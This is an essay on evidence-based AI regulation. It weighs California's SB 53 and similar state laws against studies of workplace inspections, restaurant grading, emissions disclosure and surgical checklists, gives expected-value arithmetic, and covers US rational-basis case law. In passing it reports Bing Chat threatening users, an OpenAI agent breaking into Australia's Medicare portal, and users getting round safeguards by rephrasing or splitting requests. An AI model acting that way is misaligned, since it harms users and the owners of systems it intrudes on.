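The same three researchers later studied a federal program that inspects workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The program also chose workplaces by lottery, and this time the researchers had the full list of 13,251. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the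 time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off. The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

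Other researchers studied the same program and disagreed. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no significant effect on injuries or compliance. Its trial covered 2,520 workplaces, but Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, acknowledge that implementation problems left it too weak to detect an effect of useful size. They also compared workplaces above and below the injury rate that triggers an inspection. They considered this second analysis, of 7,045 workplaces, large enough, but it found no significant effect either. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a similar cut-off but estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers.

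These studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, perhaps up to a tenth. But economists needed data from thousands of workplaces to learn even that, and they still disagree.

Frontier developers are too few for such a study. Suppose there were ten and a state inspected five at random. If all five then had fewer incidents than every one of the other five, the result would be convincing, because chance alone would produce that split only once in 252 draws. A 9% improvement would be undetectable. Employers that use hiring software are numerous enough for a trial like the federal one. A trial for frontier models would have to randomize something more plentiful than companies, such as individual tests.

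### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene, and most of its cities soon required them to post their grades. Five years later two economists, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, reported that inspection scores had risen, that diners had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Few studies of disclosure had measured its effects on health, and this one became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reported that someone cited the illness figure in 61% of the public debates over adopting grades that they could find.

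Ho and colleagues at first believed the result. They wanted to use hospital admissions as the outcome in a planned trial of grades in Seattle, but calculated that admissions vary so much that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. To find out why the drop had been so clear in Los Angeles, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, more than five times as many as the original study had used.

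The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the grades arrived, and that admissions were already falling from that peak. Between 1995–97 and 1998–99 they fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the whole state, where the outbreak was milder, so the end of the outbreak looked like the effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the neighbouring counties, they found nearly the same "effect" there. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

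Jin and Leslie (2019), in a published reply, stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the decline is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. Their explanation, the outbreak, is more convincing because it certainly happened, while spillovers could explain the result only if they were about as strong in the nearby counties as in Los Angeles.

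Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and diners, which may well be right. *Digitizing Disclosure* found a similar response from customers in San Francisco, where posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, and a prominent warning cut them by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. Grades can evidently change what diners and restaurants do, although nobody has shown that fewer people fall ill.

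Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain in an earlier version of the critique why a better study may not settle the matter. A small number of outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a sound method can miss even a substantial effect. Serious AI incidents are also likely to come in clusters, and there are far fewer of them. Legislatures tend to act after a bad year, when the numbers would probably have improved anyway, so a simple before-and-after count would make the new law look more effective than it was.

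The episode is also a problem for the view that legislators should wait for proof. A city council that required a published study before adopting restaurant grades in 2010 would have found one in a leading economics journal and adopted the grades, even though nobody had rechecked the finding.

### Greenhouse-gas reports

The evidence that disclosing a quantity can change it is better for greenhouse gases. From 2013, the United Kingdom required listed companies to disclose their emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to a group of other European firms, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the cut is uncertain, since a 2020 version of the paper estimated it at 14–18%.

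In the United States, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 2010, and the agency publishes the figures. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the figures became public. He thinks this happened mainly because managers could now compare their plants with their peers and worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect.

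Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found a similar cut of 7% in the emission rates of power plants that had to report. But companies with plants on both sides of the reporting threshold moved emissions to the plants that did not report, so their published figures improved with no reduction across the whole company.

Mandatory standards do at least make reporting more honest. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) cites an older study of electric utilities, in which 68% of those that had reported falling emissions under a voluntary scheme reported rising emissions under a mandatory one. The Fund is an advocacy group that cited the emissions studies to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in defence of California's climate-disclosure laws. Before SB 53, AI developers also chose what to tell the public about their tests, so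 they could report selectively in the same way.

The managers in Tomar's study could compare themselves with others because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every plant. AI developers have no such unit. Each sets its own tests and thresholds, so an engineer who reads a rival's framework can't tell whether her own model is more dangerous. A standard set of tests would allow the comparison, although developers could then train their models to pass those tests.

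The example of power companies shifting their emissions applies more directly. A developer that disliked SB 53's duties could build a capable model slightly below the law's computing threshold, so the risk would remain but no longer appear in the reports.

### Surgical checklists

Some mandates require a practice instead of a report. A well-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which the operating team goes through aloud before, during and after an operation. A 2009 study of eight hospitals in eight countries found that after they introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use the checklist and made them publish how often they did so. A 2014 study of more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change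 too small to distinguish from chance, and that complications hardly changed.

Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, which left less room for improvement. How they adopted the checklist may also matter. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and their teams received help introducing it. Ontario's hospitals reported their own use of the checklist, at well over 90% of operations, but that figure does not distinguish surgical teams that talked through the items from those that only ticked them off.

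The Illinois audit of AI developers could have the same blind spot, because a hurried test may satisfy the auditor as well as a careful one. Evidence that safety testing helps at companies that chose to do it would not show that it helps at companies required to do it.

### Who reads a disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest case against mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that people mostly do not read disclosures, struggle to understand the ones they read, and seldom use them to make better decisions. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure looks helpful and costs the state little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider called the whole approach a "spectacular failure", as Ho and colleagues note, although at one point they treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a success. That exception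 looks much weaker after the recheck.

Several other studies of consumer disclosure support Ho and colleagues. One that they cite found that published ratings of nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but the effect was minimal. Another concluded that report cards on heart surgery left patients worse off overall, because the cards gave hospitals a reason to avoid the sickest.

The usual reply is that this critique applies to ordinary consumers, and that many disclosures have other readers. In the emissions studies, the important readers were probably plant managers. In Gujarat, they were officials who could shut a plant down. In *Fudging the nudge*, an earlier article on restaurant grading, Ho argues for releasing detailed inspection data so that expert intermediaries can check how well a food-safety program works and explain it to the public.

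On this view, the critique applies more to California's AB 2013 than to any other AI law, because its summaries of training data are meant for consumers. Few members of the public will read the technical detail in SB 53's frameworks and model reports, but rival developers, researchers, journalists and state officials might.

Even expert readers need reliable figures and some way to use them. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator's staff considered the audits so unreliable that they reviewed them mostly as a formality. California's officials cannot stop a model's release, so they may use SB 53's reports mainly to inform the next law.

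Oregon wrote its 2018 law on drug prices partly for that purpose. Manufacturers must explain large price increases to a state agency, which must analyse the data, hold a public hearing and recommend legislation. By 2024 the agency had published five annual reports and proposed new policies, according to the Oregon Coalition for Affordable Prescriptions (2024), a group that campaigned for the law. The coalition also notes that drug prices have risen more slowly since several states passed such laws, but a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, as the restaurant grades showed. California's first summary of AI incidents, without names or details, will give its legislators much less information than Oregon's reports.

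## Should proof of efficacy come before regulation?

Nobody has shown that an AI mandate reduces harm, and similar mandates in other fields have a mixed record. Legislators can take this as a reason to wait, or pass a mandate and find out later whether it works. The choice became a public argument in September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Since then, people who disagree about almost every AI bill have described their positions as evidence-based.

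### The case for waiting

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that lawmakers should write new rules for AI only once researchers understand its "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that existing policy cannot handle, as internet worms once were. He thought the laws that already govern computer systems cover other risks. He warned that rules aimed at the wrong problem waste effort and that overreach can let the regulated industry capture its regulators. Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a stake in how governments regulate them.

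Casado pointed to failed predictions. Many people had called GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, yet companies had since deployed far more powerful models with little effect on security threats. Others had feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful example.

These cases show that alarm about AI can be mistaken, but they are weak evidence about later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal four months after that review came out.

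Other opponents of regulation object to the burden on companies. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, critics of SB 53 said it would force companies to file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and cope with a patchwork of state laws. In Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". Anthropic answered that SB 53 would only formalize what it and other developers already did. If so, the bill adds little to those companies' burden, but it also does little to change their behavior. Its benefit would have to come from getting other companies to do more, or from stopping the careful ones from cutting back under competitive pressure, which Anthropic also mentioned.

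The paperwork could also take time from safety work. Suppose a developer has 40 people who can design and run dangerous-capability tests, and ten of them spend a quarter of the year writing documents for California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The developer would lose about 6% of its testing capacity that year. The real figure may be much smaller, because lawyers can write some of the documents, or larger, because the four sets of rules differ.

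Some supporters of regulation also worry about false assurance. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 would let a developer state that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A journalist or minister who knows only that the company has a state-mandated safety framework might reasonably assume that somebody has checked whether the framework is any good.

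### Tobacco, oil and the case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from ever appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of the decisions that led its Bing Chat to sometimes threaten users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to detect.

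A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

They also draw on the history of industries that asked for more research in order to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, describes two such cases in detail. In one, studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on each pack, saying smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

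The oil industry behaved similarly. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

In both cases, the companies had evidence of the risk that the public lacked. The cases are therefore a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for restricting a product when nobody, inside or outside the company, has good evidence against it. They are also a selective sample, because historians have more reason to write about tobacco than about false alarms.

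Unlike tobacco executives, several leaders of AI companies warn publicly about their own products. Hiscott (2025), who defends the tobacco comparison in *Smokescreen*, concedes this but offers a cynical explanation. In this account, executives who stress the danger may persuade regulators that only the companies can manage it, and so gain more control over their own oversight.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a theory that companies dominate the evidence by burying regulators in technical material. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law.

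This is evidence against the theory, at least for comments. It is weaker evidence against the charge that companies delay regulation by sowing doubt, since a lobbyist can ask for more research without citing any. The study also did not cover private lobbying or the money companies give to researchers.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. "Process" regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring a risk assessment. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once.

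They list 15 goals of the second kind:

- Governments would set up AI institutes and make developers register their most advanced systems.
- Developers would document each system's intended behavior, its computing use, their internal risk assessments, their plans to reduce risks, their security measures and their shutdown procedures. They would also commission outside risk assessments and report on the system's effects after release.
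- Authorities would receive these documents in full, and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Laws would protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU fully met nine of these goals and the United States met one. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several of them.

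Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the list is too burdensome by arguing that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items. Others object that reporting leads to stricter rules, and the paper replies that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Both replies are reasonable, but process rules do more than collect information. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare developers' documents so that companies will compete to be safer. They note that lawyers now advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. Requiring companies to record dangers therefore exposes them to lawsuits and may change what they build. That may well be desirable, but a company can fairly count it as a burden. The burdens on the list also vary widely.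 Registering a model takes a form and some staff time, while an outside risk assessment can take weeks and expose trade secrets.

### Where the sides disagree

Both sides of this dispute want more evidence. Casado asks for research on marginal risk, and his firm, a16z, calls in *The Evidence Gap* for a fuller record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws. On the other side, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from many countries, urges policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

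Several groups have tried to find a position between the two camps. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They make no recommendation, and a legislature can cite the dilemma to support either acting early or waiting. A committee analysis for the California Assembly quoted an earlier version of it.

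Twenty scholars went further in *Science* in July 2025. Their lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained in an interview that governments should use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it does not keep them from acting (Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). Developers would disclose more about how they reduce risks, outsiders would test models before release, and the law would protect researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues' report for California recommends much the same, and advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is also Casado's test.

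The middle group and Casper and colleagues hold similar views on bans and licenses. In a 2024 essay, Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risks, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence may be a reason for delay. Casado also wants strong evidence first. They disagree more sharply about mandatory reporting. Casper and colleagues regard it as a way to get evidence, while under Casado's argument it would be one more new rule that needs evidence first. The disagreement comes partly from different views about who will produce the research. A government can wait for universities to do it if they can measure the risks from outside, but waiting will not reveal important facts that are in the developers' files.

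Transformer, a publication on AI policy, proposed a compromise in the autumn of 2024. Experts, companies and governments would agree in advance that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer must add certain safeguards. People who expect the ability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can both accept this rule, because it requires little of developers until a test detects the ability. Transformer favored a law that makes companies write such commitments and keep them, but thought it was too early to write the triggers into law. SB 53 is close to that design.

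### Proof of the risk and proof of the remedy

"Evidence" can refer to two separate claims, that a danger is real and that a particular rule would reduce it. Casado's essay is mostly about the danger, as is the California report's well-known example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The example is correct, but predicting the harm doesn't show whether a given arms treaty will prevent an explosion.

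Advocates of a bill often describe the danger at length and then treat the bill as justified. Opponents make the reverse mistake when they reject a reporting duty for lack of evidence of harm, even though the duty would help to find such evidence. In its later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z takes a more careful position and says Congress should use evidence to choose both which gap in the law to fill and how best to fill it.

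Evidence of a danger can come without evidence that a remedy works. AI agents breaking into computer systems are a documented danger, but the only evidence that prompt reporting helps is a few cases like Australia's. For bioweapons, both the danger and the remedy are uncertain. The Boston laboratory trial showed the uncertainty about the danger. As for the remedy, Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safeguards were improving but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Better evidence of the danger would therefore strengthen the case for acting on bioweapons, but it would not show whether SB 53 is the right law to pass.

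### What a demand for certainty implies

How much proof a legislator should want depends on the measure's cost and the size of the harm it could prevent. Suppose a measure costs C whether or not it works, prevents a harm of size B if it works, and has probability p of working. Its expected benefit is p × B, so it is worth adopting when p × B is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/B.

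Suppose a reporting duty costs $30 million (an invented figure) and could prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, the amount of property damage SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The duty is worth its cost if it has more than a 3% chance of working. A legislator who thinks the chance is 5% should vote for it, even though it will probably fail.

That calculation assumes that the disaster will happen if nobody acts. If the disaster is itself only a possibility, the duty needs a better chance of working:

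| Chance of the $1 billion disaster without the duty | Chance of working that the duty needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% |
| 1% | No chance is high enough |

The probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the probability that the remedy works, has to exceed 3%. Strong evidence of the danger can therefore make up for weak evidence of the remedy, and vice versa, up to a point. A legislator who has asked only about the danger has evidence for only one of the two probabilities.

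Demanding near-certainty that a rule works before adopting it implies that adopting a useless rule is much worse than rejecting a useful one. Let p be the probability that the rule works, a the loss from adopting it if it turns out to be useless, and b the loss from rejecting it if it would have worked. Adoption is the better bet when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, so the break-even point is where p/(1 − p) equals a/b. Requiring 95% certainty sets that ratio at 0.95/0.05, or 19, which means treating a wrongly adopted rule as 19 times worse than a wrongly rejected one. A "more likely than not" standard treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

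In the example, a useless duty wastes $30 million, while rejecting a useful one loses $970 million (the $1 billion disaster minus the cost of the duty), about 32 times as much. A legislator could justify the 95% standard only if a useless duty did more than $18 billion of damage.

No one in the AI dispute has explicitly asked for 95% certainty, but a legislator who asks for "proof" may have in mind the 5% threshold that scientists commonly use to test results. That threshold limits how often a useless measure would look effective by chance, but it does not give the probability that a particular measure works. The larger trial of federal workplace inspections missed the threshold, yet a reader could still reasonably think that inspections probably prevent some injuries.

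The arithmetic can also support Casado's side, because some measures cost far more than $30 million. A license that held back every new model for a year would delay any benefits in medicine or science. If that delay cost $5 billion, the license would not be worth it even if it were certain to prevent a $1 billion disaster. On these figures, people who expect great benefits from AI would be right to want much more proof before a rule that delays models than before one that makes companies publish documents.

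### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula depends on B, which nobody knows for the worst AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts looking at the same evidence put societal-scale harm anywhere from months to decades away. Two legislators can therefore apply the formula honestly and reach opposite answers.

A very large B causes a worse problem. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, C/B falls to 0.0003%, and almost any proposal passes, including proposals that contradict each other. The analysis can avoid this by counting the chance that a measure does harm. Let r be the probability that the measure causes a disaster of the same size, for example because officials relax after reading a reassuring report, or because a required test goes wrong. The measure is then worth adopting when (p − r) × B is greater than C. With B at $10 trillion, one percentage point between p and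 r is worth $100 billion, so whether the measure is more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one matters far more than its $30 million cost.

High stakes make evidence about a remedy's effects more important. Supporters of regulation who invoke extinction or mass death have good reason to ignore compliance costs, but not the possibility that a badly designed test makes things worse.

The formula also treats the decision as made once, while laws tend to stay in force. Suppose the reporting duty costs $30 million a year for 20 years and, if it works, prevents one $1 billion disaster in that time. The total cost is $600 million, so the duty needs a 60% chance of working to break even. If legislators instead check after three years and repeal the duty if it isn't working, a useless duty costs only $90 million, and the break-even chance falls to about 18%. A legislature that can correct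 its errors can therefore act on much weaker evidence. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, is one way to force the check.

Finally, a weak rule can displace a stronger one. A one-line warning on cigarette packs was better than nothing, but Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal regulation overrode the states' more forceful efforts. They find the same pattern in the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's worm hit 5–10% of connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the design.

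Suppose a reporting duty has a net benefit of $20 million, but passing it lowers the chance of a better law, worth $400 million, by ten percentage points. Passing the duty then gives up $40 million in expected benefit, for a net expected loss of $20 million.

California's early AI law may have weakened New York's and made Illinois's easier to pass, though legislators in both states might have enacted the same laws without it. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that, according to ARI, required developers to use reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. After Governor Hochul's amendments, the law largely matches California's. Illinois started from the same California text and added audits.

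### Rules that produce evidence

A mandate that prevents no harm itself can still be worthwhile if it helps a legislature decide what to do next. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California is starting with structured transparency in SB 53 to build the evidence base for future regulation.

Economists call the gain from a rule that informs later decisions the value of information, and it can be calculated. Suppose legislators are considering a strict law that would cost $400 million and prevent a $1 billion disaster if the danger is real. They think there is a 30% chance that it is, so the expected benefit is $300 million, less than the cost, and they reject the law. Now suppose a reporting duty costing $30 million would first reveal for certain whether the danger is real. They would pass the strict law only if it was needed, for a net gain of $600 million. Since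 there is a 30% chance of that, the information is worth $180 million on average, six times the cost of the reporting duty.

Real reports will be worth less. If they reveal an existing danger only half the time, their value drops to $90 million. If legislators then act on only a third of the warnings, it drops to $30 million, and the duty just breaks even. The reports are worth nothing if none could change anyone's vote.

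This is the best argument for Casper and colleagues' list, and it also gives a way to choose among the 15 goals. Detailed incident reports could change a legislator's mind, but a document confirming that a shutdown procedure exists probably could not. California's planned incident summaries, which leave out names and details, would do poorly by this standard.

A mandate should also get credit only for information that companies would not have published without it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such practices were still voluntary. But companies can abandon voluntary practices, and Hiscott notes that large technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before. A mandate adds the most when companies have something to hide, but that information is also the hardest to get from them.

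Legislators who adopt a reporting duty to gather evidence could check within two or three years whether it is producing any. They could ask whether the reports contain facts that nobody outside the companies knew, whether independent researchers have used the reports, and whether any official has made a different decision because of them.

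## How US courts defer to legislatures on disputed safety measures

A company that thinks a mandate is useless can sue to stop it, but a US judge will usually not decide whether the mandate works. When a law regulates business conduct without burdening a right such as free speech, judges apply rational basis review, the most lenient level of scrutiny. The company must show that no reasonable legislator could have expected the law to help, so proof that it probably won't help is not enough.

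### Milk jugs and the burden of proof

The Supreme Court stated the rule in its strongest form in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993). Cable companies need local franchises, but Congress had exempted some small systems that served apartment buildings from a rooftop satellite dish. The exemption covered a group of buildings with one owner but not a similar group with several owners. Operators who served groups with several owners called the distinction irrational, and Congress had done little to explain it.

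The Court still upheld it. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested two reasons Congress might have had. A group of buildings with one owner may be too small to be worth regulating, and an operator whose dish already serves one building could cheaply connect neighboring buildings and keep competitors out. It did not matter whether anyone in Congress had thought of either reason.

A judge who follows *Beach* works through a case roughly like this:

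1. The judge checks whether the law burdens a fundamental right or classifies people by a trait such as race or sex. If it does, the judge applies a stricter test.
2. The judge looks for a legitimate goal that the law might serve, such as public safety.
3. The judge asks whether any conceivable set of facts would make the law a reasonable way to pursue that goal.
4. The challenger must rule out every such set of facts. The state need not produce evidence, because a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

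The U.S. Supreme Court's *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981) is a better guide than *Beach* to a dispute over efficacy because both sides had evidence. In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic jugs but allowed paperboard cartons. Legislators wanted to save energy and other resources and to reduce waste, and they relied mainly on a study by the Midwest Research Institute. Dairies, plastics companies and a trade association sued. They did not deny that such a ban could serve those goals in theory, but they argued that this one would do the opposite because customers would switch to cartons, which they said were worse for the environment.

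The challengers won in the state courts. The trial judge held extensive hearings, found the evidence "in sharp conflict", preferred theirs and concluded that the ban would fail. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed. It found that plastic is recyclable, burns more easily than paper and makes landfills more stable, according to the summary in ELR's *Clover Leaf Creamery Co. v. State* (1979).

The state court also reworked the legislature's study. There were two possible figures for the energy needed to make cartons, and the lower one assumed that producers would use waste such as sawdust for energy. The court chose the higher figure, replaced the figure for plastic with a lower one, and found that jugs took less energy than cartons.

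The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Brennan conceded that the ban might not be "a sensible means of conserving energy", but the question was debatable, so the legislature was entitled to answer it. Minnesota needed only one of the four justifications it had offered, and one was almost impossible to disprove. It held that the ban might give refillable bottles and plastic pouches, which were better for the environment, time to become established before dairies invested heavily in equipment for making jugs. The Minnesota court had called this speculative, but Brennan answered that the legislature only had to be rational in thinking that the ban might have this effect.

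The ban was upheld even though the trial judge had found that it would not work. Under this test, a judge who personally thinks an audit requirement has a 10% chance of reducing harm must likewise uphold it if a reasonable legislator could expect some benefit.

Minnesota's legislators did have a reputable study, and Brennan relied on it. He also left open whether a judge could dismiss such a lawsuit without hearing the challengers' evidence. Thomas largely settled that point twelve years later in *Beach*, where he wrote that a legislature's choice is not subject to courtroom fact-finding. A company that challenges a mandate today may therefore lose before its experts testify. The legislative record behind SB 53 is far fuller than the rule requires.

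### Why judges defer

The Court has been especially willing to defer when scientists disagree. A federal law gave some addicted offenders treatment instead of an ordinary prison sentence, but excluded anyone with two or more earlier felony convictions. Doctors knew little about which addicts would benefit from treatment, so Congress could not have proved that this was the right cutoff. In *Marshall v. United States* (1974), the Court upheld the exclusion and said that legislators' options "must be especially broad" in areas of medical and scientific uncertainty.

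*Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) applied similar reasoning to abortion, which was then a constitutional right. Congress had banned one method of abortion without an exception for the woman's health, and doctors disagreed about whether that method was sometimes the safest. The Court held, five to four, that this disagreement did not prevent Congress from acting, but it left room for later challenges over particular medical conditions.

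The majority in *Carhart* reviewed Congress's factual findings and noted that some were wrong, including the finding that no medical school taught the method. When a right is at stake, a legislature can therefore choose a side in a real scientific dispute, but judges may check that the dispute is real.

One reason for this deference is that legislatures are better placed than courts to find general facts. They can commission studies, hear from anyone and change the law when the evidence changes, while a judge hears witnesses chosen and paid by the opposing parties. Judges have no special skill in settling disputes like the one over sawdust in Minnesota. On the other hand, the Minnesota trial included cross-examination and may well have tested the evidence more thoroughly than the floor debate did, and legislators can vote without reading any study.

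Courts also defer because voters can remove legislators who pass foolish laws, while federal judges serve for life. This check is weaker for safety rules, since voters can't easily tell whether one is useless. But the removal of audits from SB 53 suggests that frontier developers have political influence and hardly need judges to protect them.

Judges' mistakes are also harder to undo than legislators'. Legislators can repeal a useless reporting duty the year after a court upholds it. But if the Supreme Court strikes down a useful one on constitutional grounds, no state can try it again until the Court overrules itself, and nobody collects the evidence that might have proved the Court wrong.

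Legislators do not always repeal useless laws, however. In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of butterfat. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), a source of the "at least debatable" test. The ban lasted until 1972, when a federal court in Illinois refused to enforce it against one producer, partly because similar imitation milk had become legal. Under *Carolene Products*, a challenger may show that the facts that once justified a law no longer exist. An AI developer could use the same argument against an old testing duty, but it would have to show that the original justification no longer held, not merely that the duty had achieved little.

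Deference can protect laws that are worse than useless, such as those meant to favor one industry over another. The trial judge in Minnesota found that the real purpose of the jug ban was to help local dairies and pulpwood producers at the expense of the plastics industry, but the Supreme Court accepted the legislature's stated environmental purpose. Critics of rational basis review argue that, because the test lets a state defend a law with reasons its legislators never had, favored industries can easily present laws that benefit them as public safety measures.

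Challengers occasionally win. Louisiana once let only licensed funeral homes sell caskets, which stopped the monks of Saint Joseph Abbey from selling the plain wooden ones they made. The state said the rule protected consumers. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck it down, because Louisiana did not require a casket for burial and set no standards for how caskets were built. The monks did not need a study of casket buyers to win, because they could show that the rest of the state's law made its justification implausible.

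### Trucks, pigs and clinics

Two months after it upheld the jug ban, the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa safety law. Several justices examined the safety evidence closely because of the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Judges infer from it that states may not burden that trade too heavily even where Congress has passed no law, a principle known as the dormant commerce clause.

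*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) concerned an Iowa law that barred most 65-foot trucks pulling two trailers, although neighboring states allowed them. Truckers had to go around Iowa or use smaller trucks, which cost the industry about $12.6 million a year. After a 14-day trial, the judge found the long trucks as safe as the 55-foot ones Iowa permitted. Four justices agreed that Iowa had no persuasive evidence to the contrary. They added that the ban probably caused accidents, because trucks had to drive more miles to carry the same freight.

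Two more justices voted against Iowa because they thought its real aim was to divert through traffic to other states. The three dissenters would have deferred to the state on safety. So no majority agreed that a state must prove its safety claims.

The evidence was more one-sided in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while at least 45 states allowed straight ones and Arkansas required them. A driver who crossed both states had to change the mudguards, which could take hours of work with a welding torch. The trial court found that the curved guards were no better at stopping stones and spray, and that they could overheat the brakes and fall off. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because of the conflict with Arkansas, and said that the cost of new mudguards would not have been enough by itself.

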